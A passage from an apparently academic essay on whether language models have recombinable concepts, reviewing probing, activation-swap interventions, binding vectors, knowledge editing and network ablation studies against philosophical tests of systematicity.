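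The probes don't support a conclusion that strong, because they predict only whether an inference is valid, and a probe can often do this from the adjective alone. For instance, a probe that detects "alleged" doesn't need information about whether the noun is "thief" or "spy". Dhar and colleagues didn't train a probe to detect "red" in some phrases and then test it on "red" with a new noun, and they don't describe withholding any adjective-noun pairs. The CompComb comparison shows that the model's vectors reflect some similarities in meaning, which they could do even if the model had learned each word as a whole. The study therefore gives evidence that hidden states contain information relevant to these inferences, but it doesn't test whether the parts recombine. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal test.

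### Concepts that keep their place among other concepts

If a model has a concept of the moon that it can use in different thoughts, the concept should stay roughly the same across contexts. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. Each prompt began with examples of other descriptions and their words. The model gave the exact word 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% of the time with 24.

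They then measured how similar the hidden states were for every pair of concepts, and compared these similarities across prompts. The similarities from prompts with one example correlated at 0.80 with those from prompts with 120 examples, and this rose to 0.97 for prompts with 24 examples. So if "moon" was closer to "sun" than to "hammer" in one context, it was very likely to be closer in another.

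This is evidence of stable relations between concepts, but weaker evidence of a shared component. If a change of context rotated every vector by 90 degrees, (1, 0) and (0, 1) would become (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which are still at right angles. Every similarity would stay the same, but a probe trained in the first context could fail completely in the second. Also, the contexts in this study were lists of other descriptions, not different thoughts about the same thing. Testing recombination would require comparing the hidden state for the moon in "the moon is cold" with the one in "the moon is expensive".

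### When a model doesn't use what a probe can read

Vegner and colleagues cite Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review for the general objection to probing that reading a piece of information from a model's states doesn't show that the model relies on it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, had already demonstrated the problem by training networks on a task for which a piece of information was useless.

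Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the network decide. They then trained probes to tell past from present in a separate set of sentences. For networks trained only on the past tense, the probes were right 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes did about equally well on networks trained on sentences in mixed tenses.

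Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy for the simplest network fell from 84% to 60%. That is still above chance, and in artificial tasks the networks even retained information that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

The networks were much simpler than today's language models, and the probes were small neural networks instead of linear probes. The simplest model just added up the vectors of the words in a sentence, so the sum would be expected to contain information about the verb. But something similar could happen in a modern model. Its layers add to the input vector for "Anna" without necessarily removing anything, so a probe might recover the name from a later state at that position only because some of the input vector remains.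 That remainder would be much the same in every sentence about Anna. A probe could therefore pass the test on new combinations, and the state could meet the condition of having a shared part, even if nothing later in the model uses that part.

Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, found a model that failed in almost exactly this way. They gave a small transformer several inputs to a numerical function, with their outputs, and trained it to give the output for a new input. Each function was a small network that mixed two of six tables of weights, such as 0.6 of one and 0.9 of another.

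Six tables make 15 possible pairs. The training data contained 12 of these, with each table appearing in four of them, and left out the other three. After training, the researchers used only the 12 familiar pairs to fit a linear probe that estimated from the transformer's hidden states how much of each table a function contained. The probe could also read the proportions for the three new pairs. A probe for recombination should pass this kind of test, but the transformer itself couldn't use the correct proportions in its hidden states to compute the right outputs for the new pairs.

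The transformer could in principle have used the parts of the function, because Kobayashi and colleagues show how to construct a transformer that does. They also trained a modified version in which the transformer has to produce a short code for the function, and a separate component uses the code to build a small network that computes the answer. This version handled the new pairs, but it failed completely on functions unrelated to the six tables, where the ordinary transformer had modest success. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the ordinary transformer had not captured how the functions were built from their parts. It may have been estimating the answer from nearby examples.

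Such a change in design doesn't always help. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* reports that transformers with a similar bottleneck extracted the right variables on several tasks, but generally did no better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar cases, because later processing made poor use of the variables. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* is more encouraging. It describes a short code within a transformer's attention mechanism that predicts which subtasks the network will carry out on new combinations. This suggests that the network reuses codes it learned during training.

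These are small networks trained on artificial tasks, so they don't show how often large language models leave readable information unused. But they do show that a successful probe and a correct answer are evidence of different things. Llama 3 gave correct years of birth when no director was visible in its hidden states, while Kobayashi's transformer gave wrong outputs although a probe could read the right proportions. If a probe recovers Anna from every sentence about her, we can test whether the model uses that component by replacing it with Boris's and checking whether the answers change to match.

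## Swapping one part inside a running model

To replace Anna's component with Boris's, a researcher runs a model on two texts and copies part of its hidden states from one run into the other. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used it on short texts about where people live. In their example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. A test of whether the model can recombine its representation of a country could go like this:

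1. Run the model on this text and record its hidden states.
2. Run it on another text, in which Carol lives in the capital of Italy and Dave lives in the capital of Egypt.
3. Go back to the first text, replace the states at "Thailand" with those at "Egypt", and leave the others as they were.
4. Ask where Bob lives, and then where Alice lives.

Under the new combination, the model should answer "Cairo" for Bob, although neither text puts him there, and still answer "Paris" for Alice. If it still answers "Bangkok" for Bob, either no later computation depends on the states at "Thailand", or the model has the same information somewhere else. If it gives no clear answer, the states at "Egypt" may have represented Dave's living in Egypt as a single unit, which doesn't help answer a question about Bob.

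A successful swap is therefore evidence of both use and substitutability. The answer can change only if later processing depends on the component, and it will be right only if the component works in its new context. A probe tests neither. Amplifying a component tests use, but only crudely, because the component can affect the answer in ways that don't suit the question. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic amplified it, the model brought the bridge into every conversation, and even named it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

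Copying the states from every layer makes the test easier to pass than it sounds, because the copy includes the input vector for "Egypt", and replacing that alone would be much the same as editing the word in the text. The test is still informative because the model computed the later states while processing a text about Carol and Dave, and those states have to work in a text about Bob.

Such states did work in a version of Meta's Llama with 30 billion weights. Replacing a country's states changed the model's answer about the person paired with that country, but not its answer about the other person. When Feng and Steinhardt also replaced a person's states, the model answered correctly about the new person and showed no clear preference when they asked about the old one.

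### Tags that hold pairs together

Something must tell the model that Egypt now goes with Bob and not with Alice. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair a tag, which they call a binding ID. The tag consists of two vectors, one for the person and one for the country:

state at the person = p + b(k)
state at the country = c + d(k)

Here p depends only on the person and c only on the country, while the tags b(k) and d(k) depend only on the pair (k is 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second). To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose tag matches his.

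To test this, they averaged the states of many first countries and many second countries, then subtracted the first average from the second. The countries average out, which leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags without changing the countries. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

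| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tags swapped on the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Tags swapped on the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Tags swapped on both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length, on the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The score compares only the two countries in the text, so if the change had just made the model's answers random, accuracy would have fallen to about 0.5. A score near 0 means the model almost always gave the other person's country. Swapping the tags on both people and countries restored the original answers, as expected if the tags only have to match.

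When the researchers swapped the encoded positions of the two people, the answers hardly changed, so the tags also don't just record where the words are.

Tags from one kind of text often work in another. Feng and Steinhardt used texts with three pairs each. They erased the tags, which reduced the model to guessing, and then inserted tags from the same task or a different one. Accuracy was 0.88 with tags from the same task, 0.80 with tags from a task about fruit, 0.71 with tags from one about coloured shapes, and 0.47 with tags from one about biographies. Random vectors gave 0.31, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing. So the model seems to have a fairly general way of marking which things belong together. Every sufficiently large model they tested from the Llama and Pythia families used it, and it worked more reliably in larger models. But they also found a question-answering task on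 which the model bound things differently.

Addition is enough here only because each token has its own hidden state. The model would need something like a tensor product to keep the pairs apart within a single vector.

Feng and others (2024) later used binding vectors to build propositional probes, which read whole propositions, such as that Alice lives in France, from a model's hidden states. Vegner and colleagues point out that these experiments don't test systematicity, because the verbs don't allow the subject and object to change places. "France lives in Alice" makes no sense. With "John loves Mary", a shared tag would record that John and Mary belong together, but not who loves whom. Binding vectors are therefore good evidence for the recombination of names with predicates in Evans's grid, but no evidence about the exchange of roles that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

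The tags don't form a single record of the whole situation either. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts about objects in seven boxes whose contents change. In Llama 3.1 70B, probes of the final token's hidden state found no consistent record of all the boxes, though a probe can miss a record that exists. The model may keep separate pieces of information at earlier tokens and use them only when a question requires them.

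### Three routes to one answer

Even when a swap succeeds, it can be unclear what the researcher has moved. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) therefore designed swaps in which each way the model could find the answer leads to a different one. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the state of the last token, just before the model answers, from the second run into the first.

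| If the copied state means | The model should now answer |
|---|---|
| "the food in the second pair" | jam |
| "the food that goes with Ann" | ale |
| "the word *pie*" | pie |
| nothing that affects the answer | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the first three routes positional, lexical and reflexive. Earlier studies, which mostly used short lists, had concluded that models rely on position. In lists of 20 groups, each with three items instead of two, a small Gemma 2 model relied on position for groups at the beginning and end, but position explained only about 20% of its answers for groups in the middle. For the middle groups, the model relied more on the lexical and reflexive routes, and its remaining answers tended to come from groups close to the position that the copied state indicated.

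A model needs something like the reflexive route to answer "Who loves pie?" A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the state at "Ann" can't contain information about "pie", which comes later. The model has to use "pie" to find a pointer to "Ann" and then follow it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. A simple model that combined all three routes predicted the language models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

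Which route produces an answer matters for the generality constraint. A state that means "the food in the second pair" recombines freely, since any name and any food could be in that pair, but it isn't about Ann. It works like the slots in "X lent Y a Z". The lexical route is closer to what Evans required, because the same name leads to whatever the text attributes to the person named. A model that uses all three routes is still far from having just a list of sentences, since each route works with any names and foods. Beckmann and Queloz argue that what they call parallel mechanisms make the understanding of language models radically different from ours, and this mix of routes looks like an example.

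Few studies in this field test as many as nine models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that researchers lack clear principles for deciding when a mechanism found in one model will turn up in another. He looked for attention heads (separate units within the attention step) that attend to the preceding token, in nine training runs of each of four small models. These heads emerged at similar points in training, after about two billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied much more. It therefore seems safer to expect another model to have a mechanism that does the same job than to expect that mechanism in the same place.

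### Learning to track variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, followed a transformer as it learned to keep track of what goes with what. They trained it on short programs like this one, and asked for the value of a variable such as c:

```
a = 5
k = 3
b = a
m = k
c = b
```

The answer is 5, because c takes its value from b, and b takes its value from a. The lines with k and m are distractors. In the actual programs, the model had to follow as many as four steps.

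At first the transformer predicted numbers at random. It then used a crude rule that favoured assignments near the beginning of the program. Later it learned to systematically follow the chain from one variable to the next, passing the bindings through its layers.

Variables are a pure case of recombination, because "b" has no meaning beyond the value that the program gives it. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to bind variables to values even though it has no built-in addressable memory for doing so. Partial success on such a task is weak evidence of binding, because the crude rule that the model used midway through training got some answers right before the model tracked any variables. But a variable isn't a concept of an object, and tracking "b" through a program doesn't show that a model could use an idea of Bob in many different thoughts.

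### Replacing an operation or a middle step

The swaps described so far changed a person, a country or a link between them. Researchers can also swap the operation and keep the thing it applies to. When a prompt lists several words with their opposites, the model must represent somewhere in its hidden states that the task is to give opposites. Eric Todd and colleagues (2024) and Jack Merullo and colleagues (2024) extracted function vectors, which carry this kind of information. When researchers insert a function vector into a different context, the model carries out the operation there. Vegner and colleagues consider this a step beyond probing, because the same component has a predictable effect in new contexts. They also warn that finding parts that can be recombined doesn't show that the model normally uses them systematically.

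In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested how a model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model could get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have learned to go directly from Dallas to Austin. If it goes through Texas, replacing its representation of Texas with one of California should make it answer "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentions Dallas. When the researchers made the swap, the model answered with the capital of the substituted place.

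Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this on a larger scale with three of Anthropic's Claude models. They used a refinement of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens, which scores each token w by

s_w = u_w·(Jh)

As before, h is a hidden state and u_w is the output vector for w. Each layer has its own J, a table of numbers that estimates how changing that layer's states affects the final hidden states, at the same token and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. (The logit lens leaves out J.) This gives a direction for every single-token word. Moving a state in the direction for "spider" makes the model more disposed to say "spider", now or later.

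To swap two concepts, the researchers measured how much of each direction a state contained and exchanged the amounts. If the direction for "spider" were (1, 0, 0) and the one for "ant" were (0, 1, 0), the state (5, 1, 7) would become (1, 5, 7). The third number, which might represent anything else about the sentence, would stay the same.

In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" wasn't in the prompt or the answer, but it appeared in the model's middle layers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model's answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 such questions, the answer that fit the new concept became the most probable next token in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is a demanding standard, because that answer has to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary.

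Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the middle step, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6". If the first kind of swap worked because the direction for "ant" contains a little of the direction for "6", both kinds should take effect at the same depth. So the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number of legs.

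They also compared the lens with ordinary probes. For each middle step, they averaged hidden states to get a vector that represents the concept, then split this vector into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers kept the concept's lens part fixed. Most of a concept's representation in a hidden state may therefore have little to do with how the model reasons with that concept. This is another reason not to infer that a model uses information just because a probe can find it.

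### One representation, many tasks

If a model has a single idea of France, it should use that idea to answer any question about France. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model prompts about France's capital, main language and continent. They made the same swap inside the model for every prompt, replacing "France" with "China". The answers changed to China's capital, language and continent.

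This swap comes closer than any other in this section to Evans's series in which the object stays the same and the properties vary. But it was one of the more successful cases in the full experiment, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each. The swap made the right new answer the most probable one in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when the lens had barely detected the original concept before the swap. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may use a vector for "three" that the lens doesn't find.

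The model also doesn't use the same component for every task. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal component for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it processed the question. When asked to name the language, it answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Similarly, another swap changed the model's answer about a text's line length from 46 characters to 65 but did not change where it broke its own lines.

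This resembles Evans's contrast between a belief, which can serve many projects, and tacit knowledge, which serves only one. The model seems to have information about the passage's language in two forms. One helps it answer various questions, while the other helps it write Spanish and plays little part in answering those questions. If so, a model's fluent sentences could depend on representations that don't recombine, even if it also has some that do.

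Gurnee and colleagues compare the first form to the contents of a global workspace. The term comes from a theory in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a plan for where to shop, which you can describe and think about, unlike the adjustments your brain makes to your posture. The researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experiences, and the results about recombination don't depend on the comparison.

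A more important limit, which they acknowledge, is that the lens produces a set of concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how the model connects them. It would list the same words for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Feng and Steinhardt's tags are evidence about connections, and the lens results are evidence that one concept can be used in several tasks, but neither study shows both for the same component.

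### Swaps that work by an unintended route

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues objected that an intervention on part of a hidden state can produce the right answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. For example, suppose a hidden state consists of three numbers, (x, y, z). It is (1, 0, 1) when the text describes someone as tall and (−1, 0, −1) when it describes them as hungry. The model answers "tall" if z + 2y is positive and "hungry" if it is negative.

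The model normally relies on z. It does not use x, although a probe could read the answer from x. Changing y would affect the answer, but y is always 0.

Now suppose a researcher thinks that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries the predicate, and copies the part of the state along that direction from a "tall" text into a "hungry" one. This adds (1, 1, 0) and gives (0, 1, −1). Since −1 + 2 = 1, the model answers "tall", and the swap looks like a success. But copying x alone would have changed nothing, because x doesn't affect the answer, and copying y alone would have changed nothing, because y is 0 in both texts. The swap works only because it turns the difference in x into a change in y, which normally never changes.

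We can't dismiss a direction merely because its pieces do nothing separately, since a real part may be spread over many numbers that only have an effect together. But in the example, the swap also produces a value of y that the model never produces itself. Researchers can check for this by comparing the state after the swap with states that occur naturally. They can also avoid searching for the direction that gives the most successful swaps, because such a search could easily find one like (1, 1, 0).

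Feng and Steinhardt's result is fairly safe from this objection because they got the tags by averaging ordinary states, and each swap gave one pair a tag that the model itself uses for another. The Jacobian lens is more vulnerable, because its directions are by definition ones that affect the model's output. But swaps usually failed when the concept was only weakly present, which shouldn't matter if a swap could work just by activating a dormant direction.

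### Mappings that can match anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) raises a more general problem. A researcher needs a mapping from hidden states to names and predicates to say that a hidden state has a part for each. The paper proves that, without limits on the mapping, a researcher can match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

For example, suppose a model has 100 unrelated hidden states, one for each sentence in Evans's grid, with no shared parts. A researcher writes a code book that lists the name and predicate for each state. To move Boris into "Anna is tall", she looks up the current state, finds "Anna" and "tall", changes "Anna" to "Boris", looks up the state for "Boris is tall" and puts it into the model. The model answers correctly, and would do so for every other swap. It gets a perfect score despite its list-like competence because the researcher does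 all the recombining with her code book.

The most common remedy is to require a linear mapping, so that the same fixed part P of every state carries the name. Write s(a, F) for the state for "a is F". Moving the name from "Boris is hungry" into "Anna is tall" then gives

s(Anna, tall) + P[s(Boris, hungry) − s(Anna, tall)]

This should equal s(Boris, tall). For the swap to work with any predicates and in both directions, the difference s(Boris, F) − s(Anna, F) must be the same for every F. A hundred unrelated states don't have this property, however many numbers each contains, so an exact linear swap rules out a list of unrelated states.

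However, requiring a linear mapping also rules out some structured competence. If a model multiplied names by predicates, as in a tensor product, the difference between its representations of Boris and Anna would vary with the predicate, and the linear swap would fail. A failed linear swap is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks recombinable parts, and the test should allow nonlinear mappings as long as they are simple.

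Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, suggest making this precise by choosing the explanation with the shortest description among those that fit the model closely enough. A code book needs 100 entries, while a mapping with parts needs 20 entries and a rule, and the mapping's advantage grows with the vocabulary. They also require an explanation to match each component it describes, not only the final output, and to be detailed enough to reconstruct what the component does. Calling a component "a mathematical function" would be true but too vague to meet this requirement.

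As with a probe, it also helps to fit the mapping on some combinations and test it on others, because a code book has no entries for sentences left out of it. The researcher can also apply the same procedure to an untrained network, which has learned nothing about Anna or Boris. If the swaps succeed there too, the mapping must be producing the results.

The studies of binding vectors and the Jacobian lens are already strict in that neither method allows a separate entry for each combination. Feng and Steinhardt used one vector to change the tags on any pair of countries, and random vectors had no effect. Gurnee and colleagues calculated their directions from a thousand ordinary texts before making any swaps, and used the same directions for every question about France.

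## Damaging or revising one part and watching what changes

The swaps in the previous section last for a single run and don't change the model's weights. Evans's and Davies's tests of loss and revision concern lasting changes. Researchers can make such changes to a network by deleting or rewriting some of its weights, and can then compare it with an intact copy, which nobody can do with a person.

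### Removing the part that does one job

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested whether a network that has learned a rule with two conditions uses separate weights for each condition. In one task, the network receives four pictures, each containing two shapes, and has to find the odd one out. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it. In the fourth, at least one of these conditions fails. A network could check the two conditions separately or compare each picture with a stored template that covers both.

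After training a network on the task, the researchers froze its weights and searched for a small subset that could detect whether one shape was inside the other. They used a second training procedure to choose which weights to keep and which to set to zero. They then deleted only that subset from the full network.

Suppose the full network always finds the odd picture, while guessing would find it 25% of the time. If, after the deletion, the network scores 30% when the odd picture fails the "inside" condition but 95% when the odd picture fails the "touching" condition, it has largely separate parts for the two conditions. If both scores fall to 60%, the deleted weights helped with both.

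Lepori and colleagues built three picture tasks by combining three conditions (inside, touching and the number of shapes). They tested two versions of an image network called ResNet50 on these tasks. A third type of image network never learned the tasks well enough to test. They also tested BERT-Small, a language model with four layers, on sentences like "the senator to the side of the parents are young", where the two conditions were whether the subject was singular and whether the verb was singular. A similar task used pronouns such as "himself".

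In all 16 comparisons, the selected weights did the job they were selected for significantly better than the other job. Deleting those weights is the more informative test, and it harmed one job more than the other by a statistically significant margin in 8 of the 16 comparisons, including three of the language model's four. In the task that combined touching with number, one image network seemed to have a small separate part for touching, while its handling of number was spread widely over its weights.

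The researchers also ran the search on networks with random weights, because a large random network may contain a subset that does a given job by chance. The results for three of the six conditions tested in the standard ResNet50 did not differ significantly from these controls. Training the language model on ordinary text beforehand made its parts more consistently separable, but similar training didn't help the image networks.

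This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce separable parts, though it often doesn't. It is weaker evidence of recombination, because each network learned only one combination. To test recombination, researchers would have to train one network on both "inside and touching" and "inside and three shapes", and see whether deleting its part for "inside" impairs its performance on both.

Lepori and colleagues describe a less favourable result on reuse from Róbert Csordás and others (2021), who found that weights selected for one portion of the SCAN commands often failed on other portions. But that study did not look for the weights that handle a single operation, such as repeating an action, wherever it occurs. A network might use the same weights for that operation in every command that needs it and still fail on an unfamiliar portion for other reasons.

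### Unlearning as a test of loss

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers might use it to remove private information or text they had no right to use. It usually targets particular facts or texts rather than concepts, so it is usually not a ready-made version of Evans's test of loss. Someone who unlearns that Anna lives in Leeds should still understand the sentence "Anna lives in Leeds" and keep everything else she knows about Anna and Leeds, so successfully unlearning that fact removes neither the concept of Anna nor the concept of Leeds.

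A test of loss would have to remove the concept itself. In Evans's grid, a researcher could train a model until it no longer correctly answered questions about four of the ten sentences about Anna, and then test it on the other six. If the model had list-like competence, it could lose the four and keep the six. If one component for Anna served all ten, and the training damaged that component, the model would lose the six as well. In both cases it should keep the 90 sentences about other people, which would show that the predicates were intact.

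Even losing all ten would not settle the matter. The model might have learned only to avoid the word "Anna", so the researcher should also refer to her in other ways, for example as Boris's sister. The lost component might also be like the nutrient in Davies's memory grid, which sustains a row of entries without representing anyone.

Existing methods often don't remove even a single fact completely. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, found that edits and unlearning often don't hold for every form of the same input. So if some sentences about Anna survived an attempt to remove her, that might be because the removal was incomplete, not because the model stores the sentences as separate entries.

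### How researchers rewrite a fact

Knowledge editing, which changes a fact in a model's weights, is the closest thing to a machine test of revision. ROME, the method Kevin Meng and colleagues used on GPT-J, starts by looking for where the model stores the fact. As Budding explains, they disrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer answered "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower was. They then restored one piece at a time to see which pieces brought the answer back. The small networks in the middle layers were important.

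Meng and colleagues treat such a network as a memory that matches keys with values. The key is a vector that the model computes at the last token of the subject, here "Tower". The value is a vector that carries properties of the subject, such as where it is. If the table of weights W turns the key k into the value v, and v* is a value that makes the model answer "Rome", a simplified version of the edit is

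W′ = W + (v* − v) ⊗ k / (k·k)

The tensor product ⊗ makes a table out of two vectors, as it did for roles and fillers. The new table W′ turns k into v*. For any other key q, the output changes by

(v* − v)(k·q) / (k·k)

If k is (2, 0) and q is (1, 3), then k·q is 2 and k·k is 4, so q receives half of the change. A key of (0, 3) receives none. The actual method adjusts the edit to disturb other keys less, but the formula shows that a change spreads within that layer to other subjects to the extent that their keys are similar to k, whether or not the new fact implies anything about them.

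Some consequences of an edit do follow in practice. Budding reports that after a model was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it generated text in which one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

### Four consequences of a new sibling

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) systematically tested an edit's ripple effects, their term for the further facts that the edit should change. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Four other answers should then change, but the answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

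| Question after the edit | Correct answer | ROME's score on this kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? (Prince's full name) | Carminowe | at least 86.8% |
| Who is a sibling of Carminowe? | Prince | 26.5% |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | may now be Carminowe's | 37.9% |
| Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? (Prince) | Carminowe | 37.7% |
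| Who is Prince's mother? | as before | 37.6% |

The scores are averages over many edits, not results for Prince. The last four come from the largest version of GPT-2, and every model and method in the study scored at least as high as the first. The "sibling of Carminowe" row also covers other logical consequences. For example, if an edit gives someone a different mother, her other children become his siblings.

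The high score for full names is modest evidence that a model treats two names for one person alike, although the names often share words. The low score for consequences that depend on logic fits the formula. A question about Carminowe produces Carminowe's key, which may have little in common with Prince's, so the edit doesn't affect the answer. The question about Paisley Park Records has the difficulties described earlier for two-hop questions, because the model has to identify Prince internally before the edit can help.

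The last row is more surprising. Cohen and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, and only edits that had succeeded on the fact itself. So changing one property of a person often destroyed the model's knowledge of his other properties. This suggests that the facts about one person share storage rather than each having a separate entry. But it doesn't show that the model has a single idea of Prince. ROME overwrites a value stored under Prince's key, and that would damage anything else in the value, even unrelated facts.

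Averaged over all question types, the editing methods scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. ROME did better on larger models, but the largest one tested had only 20 billion weights. *ChainEdit* (2025), a later attempt to spread edits using logical rules, still describes logical consequences as the hardest category. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between vectors inside the model, which fits the formula.

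### Separate storage or a crude edit?

A person who learns that Prince had a brother called Nicholas can immediately say that Nicholas had a brother called Prince. Edited models score low on inferences like this, but there are two good reasons to think the editing methods cause much of the difference. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that models store facts as a list.

Different editing methods produce different failures in the same model. On GPT-2, MEND scored 39.1% on logical consequences, compared with 26.5% for ROME. But MEND scored only 17.0% on questions about the new sibling's properties and 13.6% on questions that reach Prince through something else, such as his record company. ROME scored almost 38% on both. The model was the same before each edit, so the difference must come from the edits.

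The other reason is that models do better when the new fact is in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question. This beat ROME by 29 points on a version of Llama with seven billion weights. Many of the remaining failures were also fairly reasonable, since in 71% of a sample of them the model gave no answer, for example by writing "unknown". So the model could often draw the consequences of the new fact, but ROME had failed to put the fact where the model could use it to do so.

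A model's success with a fact in the prompt doesn't show that its weights are well organised, since attention can connect the parts of a sentence in the prompt. There is also some evidence that models store related facts separately. When ROME edited GPT-J, the edited model got logical consequences right 53.8% of the time for facts chosen at random from a large database, but only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more related facts that need to change. One possible explanation is that the training text states many of those facts outright. If it includes both that Tyka Nelson is Prince's sister and that Prince is Tyka Nelson's brother, the model may have stored both, and editing one would leave the other unchanged.

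But a thinker can store facts as a list without having a list-like competence. A historian can keep her facts on separate index cards, forget to correct one card after changing another, and still use the same concepts to understand every card. The generality constraint doesn't require her to keep the cards consistent. If an edit to one fact fails to spread to related facts, that is therefore weak evidence against recombinable concepts, even if it does reflect how the model stores facts.

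Davies's own test revises what a word means. To apply it, a researcher could teach a model that an invented adjective, "glorp", means bald, and use the word in sentences about ten people. She would then train the model on one correction, that "Anna is glorp" means that Anna is grey-haired, and ask it what follows if Boris is glorp. If the model applied the correction only to Anna, the editing method might again be at fault, so the researcher should also try giving the correction in the prompt. If the model applied it to all ten people, that would be stronger evidence, provided its answers still matched the person each sentence was about and it had not started to call everybody grey-haired.

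### The same picture from two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that, much like Evans's two speakers, behave identically on every possible input. Each network draws one picture by taking a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre and giving the colour at that point. A researcher can run the network on every point and so check everything it does, which is impossible with a language model.

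One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15. A program then made small random changes to the networks behind those pictures to produce the next set. Nobody had set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layout but new random weights. They then used the standard training procedure to make it copy the skull, and the two pictures look the same.

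Each unit inside such a network also has a value at every point, so the researchers could display each unit as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different units correspond to the shape of the head, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the units form a patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the final output.

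Two tiny networks show why altering a single weight can expose this difference. Each sets the brightness of a point from its horizontal position x, where 0 is the middle. One computes 2|x|, so a single weight controls both the left and right halves. The other has a separate weight of 2 for each half.

| | Left edge (x = −1) | Right edge (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Either network at the start | 2 | 2 |
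| Shared weight changed from 2 to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Right-hand weight changed from 2 to 3 | 2 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights in the bred network and found that some weights changed the skull in orderly ways. One altered the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changes to individual weights distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. The researchers chose which examples to print, but they also published the complete set.

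Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate pieces do what one piece could do, as in a list-like competence, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent of it. The network might still have orderly parts that are spread over many units and weights, so they also varied many weights together in random directions. The bred skull still changed in meaningful ways, but the trained one didn't.

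These results show that identical behaviour can have very different internal causes in real networks, not only in thought experiments, but they don't establish which kind of organisation a language model has.

### From skulls to language models

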